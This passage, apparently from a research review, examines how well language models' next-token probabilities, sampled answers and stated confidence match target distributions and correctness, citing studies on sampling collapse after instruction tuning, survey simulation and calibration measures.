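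This objection is much weaker when the odds are given in the prompt. If four options are described as equally likely, the model has nothing to compare or calculate, yet every model tested still favours A.

### No room for working

The completion also requires the model to name the condition immediately. Experiments with arithmetic problems suggest that models work out intermediate results as they write their reasoning, not when they first read the question. A person who had to name the most common condition without time to think might also get it wrong.

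However, Llama-3.3-70B had no more room to reason before answering in the multiple-choice version of the published example. It gave its letter before its explanation and still put almost all the probability on the right letter, so a lack of room does not always lead to failure. But the right number was already among the options, and the model only had to recognise it. It cannot do that when the options are just the names of three conditions.

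After naming anxiety as the most likely condition, Llama-3.3-70B justified the choice with overall rates. It gave 10.54% for anxiety and called this the highest, although the figure for burnout was 14.56%. The model could evidently do at least some of the arithmetic once it had room to write it out, but it did not correct the word it had already written.

Mondal and colleagues point out that a reply with percentages under a diagnosis looks as if it rests on evidence. This supports their practical warning, because readers are likely to trust such a reply more than a bare guess. The warning applies to replies that begin with the conclusion. A model that calculated first might well name the right condition, and reasoning models already work in that order. A researcher would test a reasoning model by letting it write out its working in many separate calls and counting how often it reaches each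 diagnosis.

### Choosing a reply

A base model's next-token probabilities are forecasts of a kind, because its training rewards it for predicting text. Instruction tuning rewards a model for good replies, which need not be forecasts. For example, if someone asks an assistant to flip a coin, "heads" is an acceptable answer every time.

The experiment by Toney-Wails and Wails illustrates the difference because its ten prompts were requests, five for an act of chance and five for a random choice from a set. GPT-4.1's near-certain "heads" is a fine reply to one person. But the objection fails for the prompts that request a choice "uniformly at random", because they specify how to choose. GPT-4.1 still gave one Shakespeare play several times the probability it would have under a uniform choice.

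The DeepSeek results call for more caution. Toney-Wails and Wails give that model's version as R1-0528, a reasoning model. If it reasoned before replying, it could have chosen a card or number while reasoning, and a probability near 1 for that choice would then be unsurprising.

A model can also put a weight near 1 on a single token and still produce the correct overall pattern. In *D-Models and E-Models*, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a target distribution and asked each to list hundreds of numbers that followed it. One target put 70% on 2 and 10% on each of 1, 3 and 4. The other was nearly flat, with 20% on 4 and 10% on each of the other digits from 1 to 9. They ran each task ten times per model at temperature 1 and recorded the weights at every position in the list.

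Four of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B, a DeepSeek distillation of Qwen, and DeepSeek-V3, put almost all their probability on a single number at each position. Gu and colleagues call these D-models, for "deterministic". The E-models, for "exploratory", are Mistral-Small-24B, Gemma-2-9B, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o, which spread their probability more in line with the target. Gu and colleagues report the average difference per outcome, which converts to total variation distance as follows.

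| Distance from the target | D-models | E-models |
|---|---|---|
| *Nearly flat target* | | |
| Weights at a single position | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Weights averaged over the list | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| *Target with 70% on one number* | | |
| Weights at a single position | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Weights averaged over the list | 0.22 | 0.15 |

On the nearly flat target, the D-models' probabilities at a single position were about as far from the target as they could be, but over the whole list the D-models came closer to it than the E-models did. A D-model put nearly all the probability on one number at each position and varied that number from one position to the next, so its rough match to the target was visible only across the list.

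So a model that has learned the odds need not spread its probability across the options at each step, at least when it generates a list. A skewed single draw is still a fault, because there are no earlier numbers to balance, and a model that puts nearly all its probability on one number will give that number in almost every separate conversation. The E-models were not faithful either. Their highest probability at each position was, on average, above the target's largest probability. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the average was 0.897, while the target's largest probability was 0.7.

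The D and E labels also don't consistently match how skewed the models are on the lettered options. Mistral-Small-24B, an E-model, is among the less skewed models there, but so is Llama-3.3-70B, whose smaller relative is a D-model. Gemma-3-27B is the most skewed, although Gemma-2-9B is an E-model. The comparison is loose because these are mostly different versions and sizes, but it gives no reason to treat the spread of a model's weights as a fixed trait that one task can reveal.

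### What tuning does to the weights

If tuning turned forecasts into replies, base models should complete the sentences more accurately than their tuned versions. We can check this with the 2024 version of the benchmark, which reports completion results for eleven models in both forms. The ranges below show the lowest and highest average Chebyshev distance among the eleven.

| Prompt | Base models | Tuned models |
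|---|---|---|
| One die, no earlier roll | 0.06–0.17 | 0.06–0.33 |
| One die, new roll after an earlier one | 0.13–0.41 | 0.13–0.68 |
| One die, sum of both rolls | 0.07–0.16 | 0.07–0.35 |
| Two or three dice, no earlier roll | 0.06–0.12 | 0.06–0.31 |
| Two or three dice, sum of both rolls | 0.13–0.33 | 0.20–0.84 |

The best tuned models are about as accurate as the best base models in every row except the last. The worst tuned models have errors 1.7 to 2.6 times as large as those of the worst base models. When the text gave only partial information, that a single die had landed on an even number, all eleven tuned models were further from the correct distribution than their base versions. In one case the total variation distance rose from 0.23 to 0.66.

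These figures partly support the objection. Tuning often makes completions worse as forecasts, so a tuned model's weights are poor evidence of what it learned about dice before tuning. But tuning cannot be the whole explanation, because base models also made errors after an earlier roll, and nobody had trained them to give acceptable replies.

Tuning does not always concentrate the weights either. The open models that Gu and colleagues tested were tuned, and they include both D-models and E-models. Since the study did not include their base versions, it cannot show how much of the difference came from tuning.

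### Credence as the weight on "yes"

Some philosophers accept that next-token probabilities are not themselves beliefs but try to derive beliefs from them. *Are language models rational?* (2024) notes that these probabilities concern the next token, not the strength of a belief. It proposes the Minimal Assent Connection, which measures a model's credence in a claim by the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether the claim is true.

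This ties the number to a claim about the world, unlike the weight on a word in the middle of a sentence. But it has the same problem as the phrase "most likely". Suppose a model has correctly worked out that Jean has a 13% chance of burnout. If asked whether Jean has burnout, it would do best to say "no", so it might put 0.01 on "yes". Its credence would then be measured as 1% instead of 13%. Adding instructions to the question may not help, because such constraints, as the paper notes, slightly change the model or the text whose next token it is predicting.

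The argument that models fail to use the odds they can state does not depend on whether a next-token probability is a belief. It is clearest for the lettered options, where the text gives the odds, no calculation is needed and the sentence reports a random choice. It is weaker for the diagnoses until someone runs the matched control. The failure does not settle what the model believes in either case. On the view that a belief is something that helps predict behaviour, a probability of 0.99 on A would be better evidence of a belief if the same model also accepted bets on A that are worth taking only when A is nearly certain.

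## Describing a distribution and sampling from it

A researcher can compare a model's stated distribution with counts of its answers over many separate calls, without reading next-token probabilities. The researcher first asks the model to describe a target distribution, such as 70% A and 30% B, then asks for a single draw from it in each of a few hundred separate conversations. The researcher then measures how far the description and the counts each are from the target.

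In most experiments of this kind, the description is close to the target and the counts are far from it.

### Five targets and ten prompts

Jang and colleagues ran a detailed version of the test, mainly on OpenAI's GPT-4o at temperature 1. The table gives the total variation distances for their five targets under three of their prompts.

| Target | One draw per call | List of 20 draws | Probabilities as numbers |
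|---|---|---|---|
| Equal odds for 1 to 5 | 0.743 | 0.000 | 0.045 |
| Fair coin | 0.475 | 0.045 | 0.020 |
| Two options, 70% and 30% | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| Five options, 40%, 10%, 0%, 10%, 40% | 0.600 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| Five options, 50%, 20%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.035 |

A model gets the distances in the first column when it gives nearly the same answer every time. For instance, if it answers A in all 200 calls, its distance from a 70/30 target is 0.30.

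Seven other prompts tried to correct the single draws, and none did much good.

| Prompt | Mean distance |
|---|---|
| *One draw per call* | |
| Plain request | 0.52 |
| Report of the model's own skewed results on the task | 0.47 |
| Apology from the user for unclear instructions | 0.48 |
| The same skewed results, described as another assistant's | 0.50 |
| Warning about collapsing onto one answer | 0.52 |
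| Twenty example draws in the right proportions | 0.50 |
| Instruction to simulate the draw silently in steps | 0.43 |
| Sampling algorithm, written out | 0.48 |
| *Whole distribution in one call* | |
| List of 20 draws | 0.03 |
| Probabilities as numbers | 0.03 |

In the written-out algorithm, the model lists the cumulative probabilities, picks a random number between 0 and 1, and gives the option whose range contains that number. This should reproduce the target distribution if the numbers are uniformly random, but GPT-4o's were not. For the 70/30 target, A covers everything up to 0.7. GPT-4o's numbers for this target averaged 0.46 and never exceeded 0.65, so the algorithm led to A every time. On two other targets, the model also did not use its own number in most calls.

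GPT-4o has the same problem when the prompt specifies no probabilities. When Jang and colleagues asked it for a random integer from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of calls. When they ruled out 42, it returned 37 in 52% of calls.

The odds in the prompt do affect the model's answer. When Jang and colleagues swapped the 70% and the 30%, the model went from always answering A to always answering B. When they asked for 1 or 5 with equal odds and never 2, 3 or 4, it answered 1 every time, so it followed the exclusion but not the even split. Stating the 70/30 odds made the skew worse, widening the gap between the two options' scores from 6.5 to 14.75. Getting a 70/30 split from that gap would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

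Jang and colleagues conclude that the model "knows" the distribution and fails to "do" it. For these five targets, however, the prompt states the probabilities, so a model that returns "A: 0.7, B: 0.3" may only be repeating them. The small errors in the last column are about what chance would produce, since an ordinary random-number program made 200 draws from the probabilities the model gave. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4o does not choose according to odds it can repeat, much like the models that favoured option A in a choice described as fair.

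Five other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave similar results. Their lists were within 0.05 of the target in all 25 combinations of model and target, while their single draws were more than 0.20 away in 21. The bias in single draws varied a good deal between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose 47 in all 200 requests for a number up to 100, whereas GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer, 73, in only 11% of requests.

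### What tuning does to the draws

Jang and colleagues attribute most of the collapse to instruction tuning. They compared three base models with their tuned versions and found that the mean distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. In the OLMo-2 family, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training, it rose at every stage:

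- base model: 0.24
- after training on example replies: 0.32
- after training on which of two replies people prefer: 0.41
- after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers: 0.44

More training alone does not have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5-7B that was trained much further on code, without instructions, stayed at 0.17.

The base models' prompts included three worked examples and the tuned models' prompts included none, which weakens the comparison. In a further experiment without that difference, Jang and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and scaled the change that tuning had made to Qwen2.5's parameters. The distance was 0.20 with none of the change, 0.46 with all of it, and 0.52 with 125% of it. This is good evidence that tuning causes much of the collapse in these small models.

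They suggest that a reward for the single best answer makes repeating that answer the best policy, but they did not test this by training a model with a different reward. The base models were also unreliable. All three were at least 0.30 away from both of the uneven five-option targets. The tuned Llama was an exception to the trend, as it came within 0.02 of the 70/30 target while its base version was 0.15 away.

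Other researchers have found a change in the same direction. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) measured the full distribution over numbers for 15 pairs of base and tuned models, and the tuned model's distribution was further from uniform in every pair.

### When the model has to supply the odds

Opinion surveys are a harder test because the prompt doesn't give the distribution. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) asked models how groups such as Democrats or women would answer survey questions, and compared the results with real respondents' answers. They obtained each model's distribution in three ways: from its next-token probabilities for the answer letters, from 30 simulated answers in one reply, and from percentages the model stated.

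On average, GPT-4's percentages were 0.229 away from the real answers, its strings 0.278, and its next-token probabilities 0.550. Giving every option equal weight would have been 0.363 away, which is considerably less accurate than the percentages but more accurate than the next-token probabilities.

Meister and colleagues called the difference between percentages and strings the "knowledge-to-simulation gap". With $\mathcal{A}$ for the mean distance from the human answers, they defined it as

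$$\frac{\mathcal{A}_{\text{string}}}{\mathcal{A}_{\text{percentages}}} - 1.$$

It ranged from 9% for GPT-3.5 to 44% for Anthropic's Opus, and was 21% for GPT-4.

Part of the gap is noise that percentages don't have, because the sample is small. Even 30 perfect draws would be 0.115 away from the truth on average. The formula also compares two descriptions, because a string written in one reply is itself a description by Jang and colleagues' distinction. Replacing the strings with GPT-4's next-token probabilities, which comes closer to separate draws, gives a gap of 140%.

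Jang and colleagues repeated the survey test with separate calls. They gave GPT-4o 100 Pew Research Center questions, each with a five-point scale. They asked each question in 100 separate calls, one per imaginary respondent, with respondents defined by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The pooled answers were 0.46 away from Pew's results. When a single call asked for the whole distribution, the answer was 0.22 away.

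In a smaller test with 50 repeated calls, 57% of respondent-question pairs produced the same answer every time. Six traits describe a large group of people who disagree with one another, and the simulation loses that disagreement. The repetition would not be a fault in a simulation of one person, who may well hold a steady opinion. Taking the traits from people who had answered each question did not help (distance 0.48), but varying the order of the options and the wording between calls reduced the distance somewhat, to 0.36.

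These results are stronger evidence of a gap than those from the five artificial targets, because here GPT-4o could not copy the percentages from the prompt. The gap also does not depend on the model being well informed. On the 25 questions where its description was worst, the description was still more accurate than the pooled answers (0.34 against 0.49, where lower is better).

### Judging a coin and imitating one

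A model can also show that it knows a distribution by recognising it from data. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) used eleven coins whose probability of giving 1 rather than 0 ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. A computer program flipped each coin 100 times. The researchers then asked Llama-3.1-70B whether each set of results could have come from each coin, which made 121 questions. "Yes" was correct only for the eleven questions that paired a set of results with the coin that produced it.

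The model was good at rejecting the wrong coins. It made some mistakes about the right coins, partly because a fair coin often gives 48 or 53 ones instead of 50. Xiao and colleagues then had Llama produce the flips itself, one per call, and asked the same questions about those flips. These sets rarely matched the intended coins, except at 0% and 100%, and they contained too many ones.

They also measured the draws directly, at 101 probabilities from 0 to 1, with 100 calls for each. Their score is the sum of the 101 absolute errors. Llama averaged 19.81 over four wordings of the request, or about 0.20 per probability. Its score varied with the wording, from 25.36 with a prompt that gave only the chance of a 1 to 12.50 with the best prompt, which gave the chance of each outcome. A perfect sampler would score about 3, because the results of 100 flips usually don't match the odds exactly.

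To reduce the error, Xiao and colleagues adapted rejection sampling, an old statistical method that turns draws from one distribution into draws from another. In their verbalised version, the target might be a 30% chance of 1:

1. A program flips a fair coin and gets 0 or 1.
2. The prompt tells the model the target, the odds of the fair coin and the result of the flip.
3. The model explains its reasoning, then answers T to accept the result or F to reject it.
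4. The program keeps accepted results and flips again, until it has enough.

With $P$ for the target, $Q$ for the fair coin and $M$ for the largest value of $P(x)/Q(x)$, the model should accept a result $x$ with probability

$$A(x) = \frac{P(x)}{M\,Q(x)}.$$

Here $M$ is 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. The model should therefore accept every 0, and accept a 1 with probability 0.3/0.7, or about 43%. Out of 200 flips, it would then accept about 100 zeros and 43 ones, so about 30% of the accepted flips (43 out of 143) would be ones.

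Llama's score fell from 19.81 to 6.08, and the three other models tested also improved. The method helps because half of the flips now need no randomness from the model and errors on the other half have less effect on the result, even though accepting a 1 in 43% of cases is still a random choice, just like producing a 1 in 30%. If the model accepts 53% of ones instead of 43%, the final share of ones is about 35% instead of 30%, so a ten-point error shrinks to five. The benefit mostly disappears for targets near 0% or 100%. With a 1% target, the same ten-point error in acceptance leaves a final error of about nine points.

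The wording of the prompt explains part of the gain. When Xiao and colleagues removed the outside coin and always proposed a 1, the score was 11.86, still better than direct requests. Llama's written reasoning usually left out $M$, yet telling it to calculate $M$ correctly raised this version's score back to 18.45, so the gain from the wording is fragile and hard to explain. The full method still scored 7.36 with the same instruction, so its gain holds up. However, the method gets much of its randomness from a computer program, so its success doesn't show that Llama can supply its own.

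### A thousand draws in one reply

A list also differs from a set of independent draws in the order of its answers. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked eleven models for 1,000 draws from each of 15 distributions. They did this twice, once with all the draws in a single reply and once with each draw in a separate call. The distributions included a 70/30 choice, the bell curve and less familiar ones with extreme values. A model passed if a statistical test did not distinguish its 1,000 numbers from genuine draws.

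In a single reply, the best model passed 6 of the 15 and the median model passed one. In separate calls, ten of the eleven models passed none, and the other passed only the 70/30 choice. On that choice, seven of the models were about 0.3 away from the target, which is roughly the distance that giving the same answer nearly every time would produce.

Lists probably do better because a model can even out the proportions as it writes, and Jang and colleagues found signs that GPT-4o does so. Across ten separate replies, its lists of 20 draws had almost exactly the same order, and its coin flips tended to alternate between heads and tails. The advantage also depended on the length of the list. When asked for a "list" of one, GPT-4o failed as badly as before, but by a length of five it was within 0.20 of every target. The accuracy of Zhao and colleagues' models fell again when lists exceeded about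 1,000 numbers.

A list can have the right proportions and still be useless as a random sequence. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a long list of random digits and found that the list repeated every ten digits, so anyone who had seen the first ten could have predicted the rest.

### Borrowed randomness

If models sample poorly because they lack a random number, giving them one should fix the problem. Gu, De and colleagues tested this by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to each prompt. In one example, Qwen3-32B had to choose among seven colours using the number 0.639. It divided the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts, found that 0.639 lies in the fifth, and answered with the fifth colour, purple.

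This worked well once a model was large enough. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed a test for equal odds over the digits 0 to 9, and those with at least 8 billion also passed one for the bell curve, which takes more arithmetic. Without the supplied number, even the 32-billion-parameter model failed both tests. Models could also work out a random-number program's output from its code. Given the code and a seed (the number that starts the program), Gemini 2.5 Pro got the exact output for a digit in 94% of cases. But when Gu, De and colleagues told models to choose their own seeds, the models kept choosing the same ones.

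Letting the model run code can also fail to produce random samples. The Gemini models correctly called Python's random-number function, but the environment that ran the code appears to have started from the same seed each time, so separate calls returned the same few values. Telling the model to seed the generator from the clock solved the problem for Gemini 3.0 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 did not always follow the instruction.

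Newer methods try to work without an outside source of randomness. String Seed of Thought has the model write a random string and then derive its choice from it. A string involves many small choices, so it may vary from call to call even when a single number would not. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a related procedure in which the model does several steps of arithmetic on two seeds. It describes the underlying problem as a failure of execution, because models can state the odds but fail to follow them.

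### Distributions without a name

In many uses, nobody tells the model which distribution to draw from. *UNPREDICTABENCH* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) includes such cases among its 448 problems. Its "explicit" problems name the distribution and its parameters. In its "implicit" problems, the model is instead given a situation, such as an engineer inspecting six components that each have their own chance of failure, and has to give one possible number of failures. "Implicit" here refers to the prompt. For both kinds of problem, the researchers measure sampled frequencies from 100 separate calls.

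Their score, KS@100, is the percentage of problems on which a model's 100 answers are statistically compatible with the right distribution. For each problem, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the answers with 10,000 draws from that distribution. The test finds the value at which the share of answers at or below it differs most between the two sets. The model fails the problem if a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. With 100 answers, this lenient standard allows a gap of roughly 22 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues used 1,000 draws and a stricter cut-off, which allowed a gap of only about 7 points for continuous distributions. This helps explain why almost nothing passed their test.

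Even so, the best model, Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Super, scored 33%. GPT-4o scored 24%, GPT-5.4 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 5%, while Qwen3.5-2B, a very small model, scored 18%. With only two answers per problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 98% of the time. Each of its answers is plausible, so the fault shows only over many calls. These scores are for models with reasoning switched off. Switching it on added zero to four points for the four models Abaskohi and colleagues tested this way. One of them, Qwen3.5-35B, considered a range of numbers in its reasoning but kept giving the same one as its answer.

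A model may score low on an implicit problem because it misjudged the distribution or because it failed to sample from it. The surveys separate these two causes by also requiring a description of the distribution. Without that description, the problems measure how well a model simulates the distribution, but not how far its behaviour departs from what it would state.

The benchmark also provides weaker evidence that instruction tuning is to blame. Abaskohi and colleagues write that tuning slightly improved the scores of three small models, but their results by category suggest that it lowered the scores of two. The base version of Llama-3.2-1B scored 11.3% on the text and code problems together, while the tuned version scored 4.2% on text and 10% on code. Qwen3.5-2B's score fell by less, and Ministral-3B's rose slightly.

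### A false belief or a missing randomiser

Someone who always says "heads" when asked to imagine a coin toss may still believe the coin is fair. People, like language models, are poor at simulating coin tosses. Xiao and colleagues cite an experiment by Bar-Hillel and others in which people's imagined flips depended on whether the instructions mentioned only heads or only tails. They also cite Van Koevering and Kleinberg, who found that language models reproduce human biases in coin flips and often exaggerate them. The human results don't show that people are mistaken about coins, so inferring from biased flips that models are mistaken needs further support.

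Unlike people, language models have a built-in randomiser, because the software draws each token at random according to the probabilities the model assigns. To give A in 70% of calls, a model that answers in one token only has to assign A a probability of 0.7. As Jang and colleagues write, "the failure is calibration, not randomness". Failures on short answers without reasoning therefore can't be blamed on the lack of a randomiser. That explanation is more plausible for a model that reasons first, which has to turn whatever randomness enters its reasoning into the right odds.

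Wrong weights are weak evidence of a false belief about the odds. The swap from A to B suggests that GPT-4o treated a request for a draw from a 70/30 distribution as a request for the likelier option, which an agent with accurate beliefs could also do. This explanation doesn't cover the fair coin or the equal odds for 1 to 5, where no option is likelier, but habit is enough to explain a favourite there. The experiments with supplied random numbers also suggest that wrong weights need not come from a false belief, because a model that turns 0.639 into the correct colour has the odds available and can use them in its answer.

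Sampled frequencies are therefore a poor measure of a tuned model's probability estimates. If GPT-4o answers A in 200 calls out of 200, the count shows that it favors A, but gives very little indication of whether it would estimate the chance of A at 55% or 95%.

### Simulation, secrecy and advice

This failure causes problems when someone uses a model's answers as random samples. Zhao and colleagues asked six models to write 1,000 medical quiz questions each, placing the correct answer at random among A, B, C and D. GPT-OSS-120B put it at C in 55% of questions and at A in under 5%, so a student could gain marks by guessing C. In a second task, the models wrote descriptions of people for an image generator, with target proportions taken from the US census. GPT-4o made 75% of the people male, against a target of 49.5%, and none Hispanic, against a target of 20%. Images generated from those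 descriptions would contain the same distortions.

An opponent can exploit a model whose choices are predictable. Gu, De and colleagues had Gemini models act as a guard who inspects one of four servers, and told them to choose each server equally often. An attacker who knows the guard's habits will target the server it inspects least. This attacker succeeds 75% of the time against a guard who follows the instruction, but succeeded between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time against the three Gemini models, because each model almost never inspected at least one of the servers.

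In such cases it is safer to have the model state the probabilities and an ordinary program make the draws, as Jang and colleagues did for the last column of their results. The accuracy of the simulation then depends on the stated probabilities, which for the Pew surveys were still 0.22 away from the truth.

A model's inability to sample from a distribution hardly matters when it gives advice. A patient who asks how likely a side effect is wants the probability, not a simulated patient who either has it or doesn't. A doctor who asks a model ten times which illness best fits a set of symptoms should get the same answer each time, even if that illness is only 60% likely.

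## Stated confidence and the confidence shown in a model's own answers

When a question has one right answer, such as the year a bridge opened, agreement among a model's repeated answers can be a useful measure of its confidence. Repeatedly asking a model to call a coin flip, however, reveals little about the probability it would estimate for heads.

Researchers compare agreement, the share of repeated answers that have the same meaning as the answer in question, with two other measures. Stated confidence is the percentage a model gives when asked how likely its answer is to be right. Token probability is the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. For answers of several tokens, researchers often take the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities, so that answers don't score lower just because they are long. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give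 √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that such signals are not interchangeable, since a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. The names can also mislead. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), "token probability" comes from the digits of the stated confidence. The model's reply is cut off after "0.", and the score is an average over the ten possible next digits, weighted by their probabilities $P(d)$:

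$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10} + 0.05\right).$$

A model that assigns a probability of 0.6 to the digit 9 and 0.4 to the digit 8 gets a score of 0.91. This score is a more precise measure of the model's stated confidence, but it doesn't include the probability the model assigns to the answer itself.

### Fourteen answers out of twenty

Suppose a model answers the question about the bridge in 20 separate calls. It gives 1931 in 14 of them, 1932 in four and 1933 in two. When asked how likely 1931 is to be right, it states 95%, but its agreement is only 70%. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because a model that gave 1931 in 95% of calls would give it 14 or fewer times in only about three of every 10,000 sets of 20 calls.

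The stated 95% and the 70% agreement differ by 25 points whether or not the bridge opened in 1931. If it did, the 95% was closer to the truth, and if it did not, the 70% was. Judging which measure is better calibrated takes many similar questions. The stated confidence would be calibrated if the most common answer were right in 95 out of 100 such cases, and the agreement would be calibrated if that answer were right in 70.

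The mismatch is even clearer if the model gives its percentage before answering. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, treats this kind of confidence as a model's prediction of its own behaviour. The correct figure is then the share of calls that give the right answer. That would be 70% if the bridge opened in 1931, 20% if in 1932, and 10% if in 1933, and it would not be 95% for any opening year.

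When the percentage refers to one particular answer, the comparison also assumes that the spread of a model's answers matches its degrees of belief, which Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) call "sampling faithfulness" in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. A change in temperature alone can make this assumption false. If the 70%, 20% and 10% were the weights on three single-token answers at temperature 1, then at temperature 0.5 the model would give 1931 in about 91% of calls, and most of the mismatch would disappear without any change in the model.

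### The prompt can decide the comparison

Early comparisons of these measures gave conflicting results. Tian and others (2023) found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities based on sampling. Ni and others (2024) found token probability better for less common questions, and Xiong and others (2024) found agreement better than stated confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows that part of the conflict may come from where researchers read the token probability.

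Kim and Kang gave five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters questions from TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and MMLU. The prompt asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. They then kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and measured the answer's token probability when different texts came before it.

The table gives two measures, each averaged over the 20 combinations of model and question set. Expected calibration error groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. AUROC is the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence score than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

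| Measure | Calibration error (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability in the prompt that produced the answer | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Token probability therefore separated right answers from wrong ones less well than stated confidence in one context and better in the other, for the same answers. The better measure changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only clear reversals.

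Token probability had nearly the same calibration error in both prompts, but the errors were usually in opposite directions. After the bare question, it averaged 0.149 and was usually too low. In the prompt that produced the answer, it averaged 0.732 and was too high in all 20 combinations. Both measurements would need correction before they could be used as the probability that an answer is right.

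Most of the change in ranking came from the instructions. When Kim and Kang added a request for only a short guess, stated confidence no longer had a higher AUROC. A likely reason is that a chat model often begins with a full sentence unless told otherwise, which lowers the probability of a bare answer for reasons unrelated to doubt. When the models chose among lettered options instead, the context had little effect on the ranking, and the same measure always did better.

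The rule for marking answers also affects measured calibration. When an answer had to match the reference exactly, fewer answers counted as correct, so the low token probabilities after the bare question looked better calibrated even though the models and their scores had not changed.

### A confident model that looks consistent

Matta and colleagues added agreement among repeated answers to the comparison. They had a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters answer 1,500 short factual questions from SimpleQA 16 times each at temperature 0.5. They compared its stated confidence and the agreement among its answers with the probability it gave "True" rather than "False" when judging its own answer, which is different from the answer's token probability.

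| Measure | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.778 | 0.559 |
| Weight on "True" | 0.700 | 0.596 |
| Agreement among 16 answers | 0.251 | 0.825 |

Agreement was much better on both tests. (The calibration error here is a root mean square, so it can't be compared directly with Kim and Kang's.) The other two scores were nearly always close to certainty, whether the answer was right or wrong.

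Stated confidence does better than agreement on a test of consistency, however, though this is a by-product of overconfidence. The test uses questions that take two steps, such as finding out who wrote a book and then where that person was born. Supplying the author's name makes the question easier, so confidence shouldn't fall. Agreement fell in 31% of such cases, whereas stated confidence fell in only 4.9%. But a model that states nearly 100% both times passes this test without distinguishing between the questions.

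The 31% is harder to interpret because it could reflect inconsistent beliefs or a spread of answers that doesn't match the model's beliefs. Some of the drops may also be due to chance, since each share comes from only 16 answers. Matta and colleagues reply that a related inconsistency grew with more samples, but that was in a separate test of differences in wording.

### Describing the spread of answers

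A percentage leaves out what the other answers were. For the bridge, a fuller report would be "probably 1931, but possibly 1932 or 1933". In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can write such a report about their own answers.

SelfReflect scores a model's report of its possible answers by using a second model as a judge. The judge is given either the report or 50 answers sampled from the first model, then predicts a hidden word in another of that model's answers. If the report contains the same information as the 50 answers, the judge's predictions should be the same in both cases. In a check on 1,000 questions, complete reports scored better in 94% of cases than reports that left out some possibilities or details.

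The researchers took 1,000 questions from each of three collections. They compared the model's usual single answer with three summaries: one of the possible answers, given on request; one given after written reasoning; and one of 20 answers the model had given. The table shows the average distance in thousandths, where lower is better.

| Model | Usual answer | Summary on request | Summary after reasoning | Summary of 20 samples |
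|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

For all three models, a summary written without seeing samples of the model's own answers was a worse guide to the spread of those answers than a single answer that expressed no doubt. Four reasoning models did no better. Qwen3-32B scored 93 for its usual answer, 96 for a summary written without samples and 85 for a summary written with them, where lower is better. When the models could read their own answers, they summarised them about as well as people did, so the difficulty is not in writing the summary.

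The single answer is hard to beat partly because many questions have only one likely answer. For 36% of the questions put to Qwen2.5-72B, the summary after reasoning mentioned several possibilities although the samples contained only one. This may be partly because someone who asks for all possible answers could want the reasonable candidates, not a forecast of what the model would say in other calls. A prompt that explicitly asked for that forecast would be a fairer test of self-knowledge.

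These models can't describe the distribution of their own answers without seeing samples. This is nearly the reverse of the failure with coins and dice, where GPT-4o could describe a 70/30 distribution but not sample from it.

### Where the stated number comes from

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* examines whether a model works out its percentage only when someone asks for it, or forms an estimate while answering and retrieves it later. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) summarises evidence that the model forms the estimate as it generates the answer, stores it in the internal activity at tokens next to the answer, and retrieves it later. That activity also predicts differences in stated confidence that token probabilities do not explain, so the stated number reflects more than the answer's token probability.

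It may still miss better information elsewhere in the network. The same summary describes work by Miao and Ungar, who found some patterns of activity that vary with calibration and others that vary with stated confidence. The two were at right angles, so a change along one leaves the other unaffected. Other researchers identified specific circuits that raise stated confidence on wrong answers. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) also studies this inflation.

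If a model has a usable signal of whether its answer is correct, but its stated confidence doesn't reflect that signal, training might connect the two. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tried this with Gemma 3 4B, a small model, using agreement among the model's answers as the training target. The preregistered version failed. A change made afterwards worked, but because it wasn't preregistered, the result needs independent replication.

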